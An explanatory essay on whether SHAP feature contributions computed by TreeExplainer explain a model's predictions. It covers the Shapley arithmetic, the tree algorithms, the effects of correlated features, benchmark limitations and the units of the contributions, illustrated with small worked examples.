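# When a sum of feature contributions explains a prediction, and when it does not

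## What does a breakdown into feature contributions show, and why was it called a black-box explanation?

In machine learning, a model is a formula or program that turns a description of a case into an output, such as a risk score, after a developer has fitted it to past cases. The items in the description, such as age, blood pressure and sex, are the model's features. A feature contribution is the part of one output that an explanation method credits to one feature. Several well-known methods produce contributions that, added to a starting value, equal the output. Research papers mostly call this "attribution", and it is still the predominant approach to explaining models, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a 2026 article. People disagree about whether such a sum explains a prediction, and to whom.

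TreeExplainer, a method and software package from the University of Washington, is one of these tools. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced it with a diagram in two halves. On the left, four facts about a woman go into a box and a mortality risk score of 4 comes out. On the right the score is still 4, but each fact has a number beside it:

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
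|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 | +2.5 |
| Body mass index | 40 | +0.5 |
| Blood pressure | 180 | +3 |
| Sex | Female | −2 |
| Score | | 4 |

At face value, her blood pressure raised the score the most, and her sex lowered it. The authors labelled the left half a "black box" model prediction and the right half a "white box" local explanation.

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, objected to the second label. The objection takes up one short paragraph of a long survey. They grant that the sum gives the user something that the bare 4 does not. But a user who has received the four numbers and nothing else, they argue, now holds a black-box prediction of 4 and a black-box explanation of 4, with these questions open:

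- Why should the user accept the numbers 2.5, 0.5, 3 and −2?
- What do they mean in the domain, that is, in the field that uses the model (here, medicine)?
- Why does adding them make sense in the domain?

The words "and nothing else" limit the criticism to the sum as it appears in the diagram, without a unit, a reference point or an account of the method. Kovalerchuk and colleagues leave open whether more information can always turn a black-box explanation into a proper one. They also call the 4 a mortality *rate*, where the diagram has a mortality risk *score*. This small slip is easy to make because the diagram doesn't define what a score of 4 measures.

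### Trees, boxes and single cases

The "tree" in the name is a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features (is age above 60? is blood pressure above 140?) in which every path ends at a leaf with a number on it. A person can follow a small tree by hand, but in practice a single tree usually predicts too weakly, so developers combine many into an ensemble. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the popular package XGBoost, describes the final score as the sum of the individual trees' scores.

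Every threshold in such an ensemble can be read from the model file, but the full record of how one score arose is long. A case takes one path through each tree, so with 1,000 trees that record is 1,000 paths. Lundberg and colleagues dismiss this kind of record as unhelpful for most models.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues use "black box" for models that don't show the user how they predict, such as random forests, a common type of tree ensemble. Their "white box" or "glass box" models are ones that a person can read more or less directly, such as single decision trees and logical rules. They admit that size also matters, since hardly anyone could meaningfully trace a branch with 50 conditions. Both terms describe models in their usage, but the TreeExplainer diagram applies "white box" to the list of contributions beside the model. The explanation doesn't make the ensemble itself any more readable,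 so whether the label is justified depends on the list alone.

"Local" means the explanation concerns one prediction. A global explanation ranks the features for the model as a whole and can miss what matters for a particular person. *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), the Allen School's announcement of TreeExplainer, mentions high blood protein, which is a minor factor in the mortality model overall but extremely important for some individuals.

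### From one output to several numbers

The general form of the sum comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They start from the remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. An ensemble is too complex for that, so they put a simpler "explanation model" in its place, and the kind they study is a sum with one term per feature. For a model $f$ and a case $x$ with $M$ features, the version that matters here is

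$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M .$$

Each $\phi_i$ is the contribution of one feature, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the output one would predict without knowing any of the features. The base value is usually the model's average output over some set of cases. Together, these terms form an additive breakdown. The diagram shows no base value, and its four contributions add up to 4 on their own, so the base value is either zero or missing from the diagram. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as an *interpretable* approximation of the original model, and they assume that a sum of this kind is interpretable. Kovalerchuk and colleagues reject that assumption.

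Adding up to 4 is a weak requirement, because the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 1 also meet it. To choose one set of numbers, TreeExplainer uses the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the total when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output is the total.

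An invented model has two features, a person's age and blood pressure, and an average output of 1. Its expected output is 2 given only the age, 1.5 given only the blood pressure, and 4 given both.

| Order of joining | Age adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then blood pressure | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Blood pressure, then age | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.25 |

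The breakdown is therefore 4 = 1 + 1.75 + 1.25. Age raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 2.5 if it is added second, because the two features together raise the output by 3 while their separate effects sum to only 1.5. Averaging over the two orders splits the extra 1.5 equally between the features.

With more features the recipe is the same. Write $f_x(S)$ for the expected output when one knows only the features in the set $S$, and $P_i^R$ for the features that come before feature $i$ in the order $R$. Then

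$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[f_x(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f_x(P_i^R)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all $M!$ orders. A contribution of this kind is a SHAP value (short for SHapley Additive exPlanation). Four features have 24 orders. The actual mortality model behind the TreeExplainer work had 79 features, and the number of orders for those has 117 digits, so nobody computes the average by listing them; TreeExplainer gets the exact result from the structure of the trees.

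Why this rule and not another? Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, the version that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2020, answer with a uniqueness theorem. Suppose one has already decided how to work out $f_x(S)$. Then the Shapley value is the only way of assigning contributions that meets all of these conditions:

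- *Local accuracy*: the base value and the contributions add up to the output.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its contribution does not fall.
- *Missingness*: a feature that never changes the expected output gets zero.

This is what "optimal" means for these explanations. The theorem ranks ways of assigning contributions to features, and it assumes that the explanation is a sum of those contributions.

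### Explained, explainable and quasi-explainable

The three questions rest on a distinction between *explainable* and *explained* models, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues draw at the start of their survey. They give the example of a rule that assigns a case to class 1 if $x_1 > 5$, $x_2 < 7$ and $x_3 > 10$. If the three features mean something in her field, an expert can understand the rule and apply it to a new case, but she may still not know why it should hold. Such a model is explainable, and it becomes explained only when she accepts it based on both its accuracy on data and some knowledge or reasoning from outside the dataset. They point out that science often has models that are explainable but not yet explained, such as Kepler's empirical law, which was found before the theory behind it.

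A model is explainable in this sense only if it is stated purely in the terms of the domain. It is *quasi-explainable* when its explanation uses terms foreign to the domain, such as distances, weights or hidden layers. A quasi-explanation may make sense to a data scientist, but Kovalerchuk and colleagues are not surprised that domain experts still call such models black boxes and tend to avoid them.

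The survey illustrates the idea with a neural network that classifies a picture as a boat. A heatmap marks the pixels that counted most, which lie on the mast. The viewer finds this convincing because she knows what a mast is, but the heatmap doesn't contain that knowledge. If a radiologist looking at a scan cannot match the marked pixels to a tumour or some other medical concept, they explain nothing to her. An engineer can tell her *how* the software found the pixels, but she wants to know *why* they are the right ones. The survey calls this explaining one black box with another, and treats the TreeExplainer sum as a case of the same kind.

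On these definitions, the sum fails because of the +3 next to the blood pressure and the plus signs, which are not medical terms. The feature names are fine, since age and blood pressure are. The demand for a reason to *accept* the numbers sounds like the standard for an explained model, which the survey's own rule does not meet, although the survey counts logical rules among the white boxes. So the objection seems to combine two standards. The more damaging charge is that the sum is not even explainable, since most models also fall short of "explained".

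The phrase "black-box explanation" sounds harsher than Kovalerchuk and colleagues' position. They do not ask anyone to stop developing models that have only quasi-explanations, and they accept explaining one black box with another as a first step, provided that further steps follow.

### What TreeExplainer's authors meant by "interpretable"

Lundberg and colleagues had a different goal. In their paper, interpretability means that "we can understand how the model uses input features to make predictions". This definition doesn't mention domain knowledge, so a breakdown could fully meet it even if the model made no medical sense. Such a breakdown would still be useful. They warn of models that rely on spurious correlations and could seriously harm patients, and people have to notice that reliance before they can object to it.

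Their best evidence of that use comes from a simulated deployment. They trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict the duration of procedures, ran it on the next three years, and partway through deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but it was clear in the plot for room 6 when they broke the error down by feature with the same Shapley arithmetic. The same monitoring also turned up a real and previously unnoticed fault in the electronic records. Kovalerchuk and colleagues would probably not object to this use, since the user is an engineer and "the error that room 6 contributes" is a phrase in the engineer's own language.

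The dispute is about whether the breakdown helps a doctor. Lundberg and colleagues write that local explanations let doctors make better-informed decisions where they would otherwise have to trust an algorithm blindly. Their evidence from people is a comparison with human consensus in 12 scenarios built on simple models, where the Shapley-based methods agreed with human intuition every time. This is some evidence of how people like to divide credit, but it has little bearing on whether a physician who sees a contribution of +3 understands her patient's risk any better.

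Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, describe the goal of all interpretability research as convincing the end user, here the physician, that the model is good enough to use. They complain that the field has settled for models whose arithmetic is easy to follow, and they want researchers to limit the unconditional use of SHAP and pay more attention to decision trees and logical rules. *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk, 2025) presents a model of this kind, in which a case belongs to a class if each of its features lies between a stated minimum and maximum. These limits are in the units in which the clinic measured each feature, such as blood pressure or age.

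In practice, the two standards are easily confused. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a 2025 hospital study, used TreeExplainer to show which features lay behind individual patients' predictions. It praised SHAP values for being locally accurate, which it took to mean that "each pathway prediction can be explained". Lundberg and colleagues define local accuracy to mean only that the values add up to the model's output. The study's reading follows only if a correct sum is already an explanation, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues had denied.

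Their three questions organise the sections that follow. Whether anyone should accept the numbers depends, to begin with, on how TreeExplainer computes them.

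## How does TreeExplainer compute the contributions?

The Shapley formula uses $f_x(S)$, the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A tree can't compute this directly because it needs a value for every feature it tests. TreeExplainer therefore needs a rule for handling unknown features and a way to compute the Shapley average without listing every subset. A small tree worked by hand shows both steps.

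For example, a tree might use two yes-or-no features, A and B, and predict 100 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its first test, the root, is on A. Cases with A = 0 end at a leaf worth 0, and cases with A = 1 go on to a test of B. The case to explain has A = B = 1, so the tree predicts 100.

Suppose A and B behave like two independent fair coins. A quarter of all cases then have both, and the base value is 25. Knowing only that A = 1 raises the expected output to 50, since B will be 1 half the time, and knowing only that B = 1 does the same. The SHAP value of A is

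$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(50 - 25) + (100 - 50)\right] = 37.5,$$

and B gets 37.5 as well.

Ando Saabas proposed an older method that follows only the path the case takes and credits each change in the expected output to the feature tested at that point. The expected output goes from 25 to 50 at the test of A and from 50 to 100 at the test of B, so A gets 25 and B gets 50. This amounts to using one order of joining, the order in which the tree tests the features. SHAP, the software package that contains TreeExplainer, still offers Saabas values as a fast approximation, with a warning in its documentation that they put too much weight on the lower splits.

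Both breakdowns add up to exactly 100. The package checks the sum by default, which helps catch bugs, but both would pass.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Saabas values violate consistency, which Lundberg and colleagues require alongside local accuracy and missingness. Consistency means that if two models $f$ and $f'$ satisfy $f'_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f'_x(S) \ge f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)$ for every set $S$ of features without $i$, then $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$.

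Saabas values can break this condition. Suppose the model changes so that B = 1 adds a further 10 to the output, whatever A is. The model now relies on B more than before, and a training algorithm would put B at the root because it has become the better feature to split on first. When A = B = 1, the expected output then rises from 30 to 60 after the test of B, and to 110 after the test of A. B's Saabas value drops from 50 to 30 because B moved up the tree. B's SHAP value rises from 37.5 to 42.5, and A's stays at 37.5.

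The three conditions don't single out the Shapley value, so the uniqueness theorem needs a fourth. Consider a rule that always adds the features in alphabetical order and credits each with the change it makes. This rule is locally accurate, consistent and gives zero to features that never matter, and for the original tree it yields 25 and 50. (Saabas's method doesn't meet all three conditions because its order changes with the tree.) The fourth condition, *symmetry*, excludes the alphabetical rule by requiring that two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same contribution. This is a mild requirement, but it makes the contributions 37.5 and 37.5. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, keep symmetry as a condition when they describe the game theorist Peyton Young's version of the theorem.

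Local accuracy, the requirement that contributions add up to the output, rules out the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. Filom and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value is symmetric and consistent and gives zero to irrelevant features. It weights every subset of the other features equally, and its contributions generally don't add up to the output. Since the theorem assumes local accuracy, it isn't evidence that the model's behaviour really divides into a sum. It therefore gives only a conditional answer to Kovalerchuk's first question, why a user should accept the numbers. If the user accepts these requirements and this $f_x(S)$, no other numbers are possible.

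### How the algorithm avoids listing the subsets

Even if we went through subsets of features instead of orders, the mortality model would have $2^{79}$ subsets, about $6 \times 10^{23}$. Trees allow several shortcuts.

An ensemble's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of its trees, and Shapley values carry over sums. TreeExplainer can therefore explain one tree at a time and add the results:

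$$\phi_i(\text{ensemble}) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \phi_i(\text{tree } t).$$

In a random forest of $T$ trees each weight $\eta_t$ is $1/T$, and in boosted trees the weights reflect the learning rate, a factor that shrinks each tree's influence. A feature that a tree never tests gets zero from that tree. This matters in practice, since most trees in an ensemble test only some of the features. (The addition takes place on the scale on which the trees themselves add up, which need not be a probability.)

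For a single tree, the expected output is the sum of each leaf's value times the weight that reaches it. In the *path-dependent* mode, TreeExplainer finds these weights by walking down from the root. If the feature at a split is known, it follows the branch the case would take. Otherwise, it follows both branches and divides the weight in the proportions in which the training cases divided there. The weight that reaches a leaf is therefore a product with one factor for each feature on the path. For feature $j$, the factor is $o_j$ when $j$ is known and $z_j$ when it is unknown. Here $o_j$ is 1 if the case would take this branch and 0 if it wouldn't, and $z_j$ is the share of training cases at the split that took this branch.

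The Shapley formula weights a subset only by its size, so all subsets of the same size can go into one pot. Suppose a path has $d$ features and one wants the contribution of feature $i$. Multiply out

$$\prod_{j \neq i} (z_j + o_j t) = c_0 + c_1 t + \dots + c_{d-1} t^{d-1}.$$

The coefficient $c_k$ is the total weight over all sets of $k$ known features. A leaf worth $v$ then adds

$$v\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{k!\,(d-1-k)!}{d!}\, c_k$$

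to the contribution of $i$. Here the path has $d$ coefficients where it had $2^{d-1}$ subsets.

In the A-and-B tree, only the leaf worth 100 contributes. With fair coins, $z_A = z_B = 0.5$ and $o_A = o_B = 1$. For A, the product has one factor, $0.5 + t$, so $c_0 = 0.5$ and $c_1 = 1$, and both weights are ½. The leaf adds $100 \times 0.5 \times (0.25 + 0.5) = 37.5$ to A's contribution, as before.

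The software carries a running list of the pooled weights down the tree and updates it at every new test, so it never has to multiply out these products from scratch. At each leaf, it removes the features from the list one by one. If a path tests the same feature twice, the software merges the two tests into one factor. Removing one feature takes about as many steps as the path is long, and there are at most that many features to remove. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the running time grows as $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^M$ for the direct method with $M$ features. With 1,000 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves each, $TLD^2$ is about 2.3 million, which an ordinary laptop handles easily.

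The *interventional* mode instead gives an unknown feature the value it has in another case. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, explain it with one background case at a time. To find $f_x(S)$, they run the model on a hybrid that takes the features in $S$ from the case under explanation and the rest from the background case. To avoid building every hybrid, the algorithm sends both cases down the tree together. At a split where both take the same branch, it makes no difference which case supplies the feature. When they take different branches, the algorithm follows both and records which case each branch belongs to.

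Suppose that on the way to a leaf worth $v$ the two cases part on $n$ features, and the path follows the explained case on $s$ of them. Each of those $s$ features gets $+v\,(s-1)!\,(n-s)!/n!$, and each of the other $n-s$ gets $-v\,s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$. Summed over the leaves, this is the exact Shapley value against that one background case. In the small tree there are four possible background cases:

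| Background case | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 100 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 50 | 50 |

A feature's SHAP value is the average of its contributions over the background data. With fair coins, each row has a weight of one quarter, and A's average is again 37.5. The algorithm needs only one pass per background case, so its running time grows as $TL$ times the number of background cases.

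### Correlated features

The two modes agree so far, and Filom and colleagues note that they always do when the features are independent, but real features seldom are. Suppose the tree stays the same but A and B tend to occur together: 40% of cases have A = B = 1, 10% have only A, 10% have only B, and 40% have neither. The base value is now 40. The output for the case is still 100, so the contributions must sum to 60.

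| Treatment of an unknown feature | Expected output, A known | Expected output, B known | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Path-dependent, A at the root | 80 | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Path-dependent, B at the root | 50 | 80 | 15 | 45 |
| True conditional expectation | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |

The interventional mode draws the unknown B from the whole population, where half the cases have B = 1, so it gives 50. The true conditional expectation averages over only the cases with A = 1. Since 80% of those have B = 1, it is 80.

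The path-dependent mode mixes the two, using the conditional value for the feature at the root and the substitution value for the feature below it. Suppose A is at the root. When only A is known, TreeExplainer sends the weight into the branch where 80% of the training cases had B = 1, which gives the conditional value of 80. When only B is known, it reaches the test of A first and splits the weight in half. This split doesn't account for the fact that a case with B = 1 probably has A = 1 too, so the result is the substitution value of 50. If the training algorithm had put B at the root, the tree would compute the same function, but the contributions of A and B would swap.

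More training data can't fix this, because the percentages in the example are already exact. The tree doesn't hold the necessary counts. With A at the root, it records that 50% of cases had A = 0, 10% had only A and 40% had both. It doesn't split the cases with A = 0 by B, so the tree alone doesn't determine how common B = 1 is.

Training could produce either of two trees that compute the same function, as an example from Filom and colleagues shows. Their function takes one value on the lower half of a square and two different values on the upper left and upper right quarters. One tree tests the vertical position first and the other tests the horizontal position first. They are nearly tied on the measures that training algorithms use to pick a split, so a small change in the sample could decide between them. For cases in the upper left quarter, which are 27% of the data, the contributions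 of the horizontal and vertical positions are about −0.49 and −0.25 from one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 from the other. The interventional contributions are about −0.40 and −0.35 from both. Filom and colleagues, who work at the lender Discover Financial Services, mention that American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. An applicant's main factor should hardly depend on which of two equivalent trees the software built.

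None of this violates the consistency condition. The two trees have different $f_x(S)$ in the path-dependent mode, and the theorem takes $f_x(S)$ as given.

The path-dependent mode was originally meant to estimate the conditional values, and the literature still conflates the two. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions* (2025), for instance, treats "observational" (that is, conditional) and "path-dependent" as two names for one estimate. The table shows that they can differ widely even with two features and perfect data.

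### Substituted values or conditional expectations

In the table, the interventional and conditional contributions are the same only because A and B play interchangeable roles in this model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an even simpler model in which they differ. The output is $x_1$, and the model ignores $x_2$. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in the data they are always equal. The base value is ½. When both features are 1, the conditional contributions are ¼ each, because anyone who knows $x_2$ also knows $x_1$. The interventional contributions are ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

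Janzing and colleagues consider the first result plainly wrong as an explanation of the model. They distinguish a person's features from the numbers fed into the program. Those inputs cause the program's output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. To find the influence of some inputs, one sets them and lets the others vary as they usually do, independently of the ones that were set. This leads to substitution, which is called "interventional" because one intervenes on the program's inputs and not on the patient. The original theory behind SHAP was based on conditional expectations, with substitution as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that substitution is the right concept and that attempts to improve on it are a mistake. They report that TreeExplainer's developers changed the software accordingly.

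However, substitution can evaluate the model on cases that may not exist. In the example just given, it pairs $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$, which never happens, and in medical data it can pair a man's sex with a pregnant woman's test results. Training does not ensure that the model gives sensible outputs for such cases. A model that outputs 1 only if both features are 1 agrees with the model that copies $x_1$ on every case that can occur, but its interventional contributions are ¼ and ¼ instead of ½ and 0. Conditional expectations give ¼ and ¼ for both models. A developer may welcome the difference in interventional contributions, since these are two different programs and a good explanation should tell them apart. It is harder to see why the difference should matter to a doctor, who only sees cases that can occur.

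*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional contributions depends on what the explanation is for. It calls interventional contributions "true to the model" because a feature that the model never uses gets zero. Conditional contributions share credit among features that carry the same information, which makes them "true to the data". The paper includes an experiment in support of each.

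Chen and colleagues used loan data from LendingClub, an online lender, and a logistic regression that predicts default. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution, reset up to ten of them to their averages one at a time, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The interventional ranking lowered the prediction much faster. In a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, the interventional contribution is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average, and this is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is reset to its average. Chen and colleagues point this out when they explain the result. The experiment illustrates what the definition is good for, but it is not strong evidence for the definition because the result could hardly have been different.

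Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 true genes than interventional contributions did, because they gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. The definition of conditional contributions didn't guarantee this result. But interventional contributions recovered more of the true genes when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. A researcher who wants to learn about the world might therefore do as well by changing the model as by changing the type of contribution.

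Conditional contributions can give credit to features that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a linear mortality model fitted to 25,535 people from an American health survey. It still received conditional contributions, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model did use. An auditor could use this effect to catch a model that relies on a stand-in for a forbidden feature such as race. But including body mass index in the explanation also shrank the contributions of the four features that the model used, even though the model was unchanged.

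TreeExplainer has no setting for true conditional expectations. Computing them requires estimating how all the unknown features behave given every possible set of known ones, which is hard to do from a finite dataset. The path-dependent mode is fast, and it needs no background data because the counts are already in the model file. But it would be hard to defend on principle after the example with the two roots.

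Many users probably make this choice without knowing it. According to the package's documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. For the correlated A-and-B tree, omitting the background data changes the contributions from 30 and 30 to 45 and 15. Researchers also still disagree about the right way to turn a model into a game. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy", nearly the same words Chen and colleagues used six years earlier.

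### What "exact" means

Given the trees, the case and a definition of $f_x(S)$, TreeExplainer returns the exact values one would get by going through every order of joining, up to rounding. General-purpose methods, which don't use the model's structure, usually sample some of the orders and return an estimate. Removing that sampling error is a real achievement, but all four rows of the table above are also exact in this sense.

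In the interventional mode, the contributions also depend on the background data. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 cases, and Filom and colleagues note that the original experiments used 200. The result is exact for those 200 cases but only an estimate for the population they came from. The estimate's average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of background cases. Deliberately choosing a different population, such as only healthy patients, changes what the contributions measure, not just their precision.

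Filom and colleagues removed the need for background data for models made of symmetric trees, which apply the same test at every node on a level. The CatBoost package builds trees of this kind. A symmetric version of the A-and-B tree would test B on both sides, giving it four leaves with training shares of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. The interventional calculation needs only these shares, which come from the whole training set. The method computes the contributions for every leaf in advance and stores them in tables, so explaining a new case takes little more than looking up its leaf in each tree.

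### The 21-metric benchmark

Lundberg and colleagues also benchmarked TreeExplainer against other methods, including Saabas values, sampling-based estimates of Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs around one case. They used 21 metrics, including running time, how closely the contributions add up to the output, and whether the method guarantees consistency.

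The other 18 metrics measure how keeping or removing a case's top-ranked features changes the model's output or accuracy. The features can be ranked by the most positive contributions, the most negative, or the largest of either sign, so the choice between keeping and removing them makes six metrics. Each of the six has three versions, because a removed feature can be filled in with its average, with values from randomly drawn cases, or with values that fit the remaining features according to their correlations.

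The main results come from a single decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees trained on a chronic kidney disease dataset. A further check used a smaller set of metrics (thirteen, according to the captions) on two simulated datasets with 60 features each, one with independent features and one with tightly correlated groups. TreeExplainer consistently outperformed the alternatives.

The 18 related metrics reward a method for finding the features whose removal changes the output most. Interventional SHAP values are averages of the effects of such removals, so these metrics favor them. The loan experiment had a stronger form of the same problem. A method that is consistent and adds up by construction also automatically satisfies two of the remaining metrics. The benchmark does show that TreeExplainer is fast and ranks features by their effect on the model better than its rivals do. It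 doesn't test whether 45 and 15 is a better answer than 30 and 30, and none of its metrics involves a reader.

### Contributions with error margins

TreeExplainer computes exact contributions from leaf values that are estimates, sometimes based on only a handful of training cases. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examine how far a contribution could move if the training data had included a few more cases. If a leaf holds 60 cases, 20 of them with the disease, it predicts ⅓. With one more case whose diagnosis is unknown, the prediction could be anywhere from 20/61 to 21/61. When the structure of the tree is fixed, every SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so ranges for the leaves give a range for each contribution. In the cautious version of the method, the user sets a small number of extra cases, and the algorithm places them one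 by one in the leaves where they could change the contribution most.

Their example is a single tree that predicts diabetes, with two extra cases. For one patient whom the tree classes as non-diabetic, blood glucose has the largest plain SHAP value, 0.137 against diabetes, followed by body mass index at 0.130. Their intervals, 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135, overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain. Both intervals are well above the one for age, which ends at 0.073. For a second patient, glucose has the largest value, 0.357, and no other feature is close. A doctor who sees only the plain SHAP values cannot tell that the ranking is less certain for the first patient than for the second.

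The intervals assume a fixed tree structure, so they don't account for the possibility that a new sample would put a different feature at the root. To test how much this matters, Zhu and colleagues retrained each model on 100 resampled versions of its data, then compared how the contributions ranked by their spread across the retrained models and by the width of their intervals. The two rankings agreed well in random forests, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 across four datasets, including the mortality data from the TreeExplainer work. The correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57 in single trees, where changing one split at the top can rearrange everything below it.

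## What unit are the contributions in, and what are they measured against?

A contribution has the same unit as the model's output. In the TreeExplainer diagram, the +3 beside the blood pressure and the +2.5 beside the age are both in the unit of the model's score, not in millimetres of mercury or years. Lundberg and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it makes the contributions within one model comparable even when the features are as different as weight and age. But readers can't interpret a contribution unless they know what the output measures, and the diagram gives no unit for its score of 4. Kovalerchuk and colleagues asked what the numbers mean in the domain, and any answer has to start with the unit and the base value.

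### Three readings of the 4

A mortality score of 4 could be the logarithm of a hazard, the log-odds of dying, or a risk in percentage points.

The hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die at a given time. Medical researchers often use a Cox proportional hazards model, which gives every person a fixed multiple of one reference hazard $h_0(t)$:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{f(x)}.$$

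If the 4 is $f(x)$, the woman in the diagram has $e^4 \approx 54.6$ times the reference hazard. Adding in the exponent is the same as multiplying, so the four contributions turn into four factors:

$$54.6 \approx 12.2 \times 1.65 \times 20.1 \times 0.135.$$

Her blood pressure multiplies her hazard by about 20, and her sex cuts it by 86%.

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the 4 is in percentage points, her risk of death is 4%. If it is in log-odds, her risk is 98.2%, and the same four factors multiply her odds of dying.

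| Reading | Score of 4 | Blood pressure, +3 | A base value of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log hazard | 54.6 times the reference hazard | multiplies the hazard by 20.1 | the reference hazard |
| Log-odds | 98.2% risk | multiplies the odds by 20.1 | 50% risk |
| Percentage points | 4% risk | adds 3 points | no risk |

The mortality model in the TreeExplainer paper was an XGBoost ensemble of 6,765 trees, trained with the loss function of a Cox model, so Lundberg and colleagues read its contributions as log hazards. They report that men score about 0.6 higher than women, which corresponds to about seven years of age. If the diagram shows this model, the 4 is a log hazard.

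However, the diagram's numbers are probably only illustrative. The woman in it has a blood pressure of 180, which in the real model contributes between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the person's other features. That multiplies the hazard by 1.2 to 1.8, whereas a contribution of 3 would multiply it by 20. A contribution of −2 for being female is also hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.6 between the sexes. The caption describes the numbers as a measure of credit but doesn't name a unit or dataset.

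The four numbers add up to 4 without a base value, which is harmless only if they are contributions to the log hazard. In a Cox model, adding a constant to everyone's score and shrinking the reference hazard to match changes no prediction, so the average score can be set to zero by convention. In log-odds, a base value of zero would mean a background group centred on a 50% risk, but only about a third of the people in the mortality dataset had died by the end of the follow-up. In percentage points, it would mean a background group in which nobody had any risk, since risks can't be negative and so can't cancel out.

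Even with the unit settled, a doctor can't use a log hazard of 4 to work out how likely the woman is to die without knowing the reference hazard. On this reading, the 4 is the logarithm of the ratio between her death rate and the reference rate. If someone with the reference hazard has a risk $r$ of dying within a certain period, hers is $1-(1-r)^{54.6}$. This is 5% if $r$ is 0.1%, 42% if $r$ is 1%, and 99.7% if $r$ is 10%.

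The unit answers part of Kovalerchuk and colleagues' objection. "+3" is not a medical statement, but the unit lets us translate it into one, "about 20 times the reference death rate", and doctors regularly read such hazard ratios in clinical papers.

### What TreeExplainer explains by default

Lundberg and colleagues' three medical models have outputs in three different units. The mortality model's is a log hazard, the kidney disease model's is the log-odds of kidney failure within four years, and the hospital model's is the duration of a procedure. TreeExplainer doesn't convert any of these. According to the SHAP documentation, the default is to explain the "raw" output of the trees, and what this is depends on the package that built them:

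| Type of model | Default unit of the contributions |
|---|---|
| Regression models | the predicted quantity, such as minutes or dollars |
| XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers with two classes | log-odds |
| scikit-learn random forest classifiers | probability, with a separate set of contributions for each class |

A data scientist who fits a random forest and an XGBoost model to the same patient data will get contributions in probability from the random forest and in log-odds from XGBoost. A contribution of 0.2 is 20 percentage points in the random forest, but in the XGBoost model it never moves the probability by more than 5 points.

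According to the documentation, the base value and the contributions may not add up to the number that the model's own prediction function returns. For example, an XGBoost classifier may report a risk of 95.3% for a patient whose base value and contributions add up to 3. The logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the total $s$ into the risk $p$, but it can't be used to convert the contributions separately.

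The software can also break down the probability, but only in the interventional mode. Someone who passes an XGBoost classifier without background data therefore gets path-dependent contributions in log-odds. The software's automatic check that the contributions add up runs only on the raw score, so it doesn't cover the probability option.

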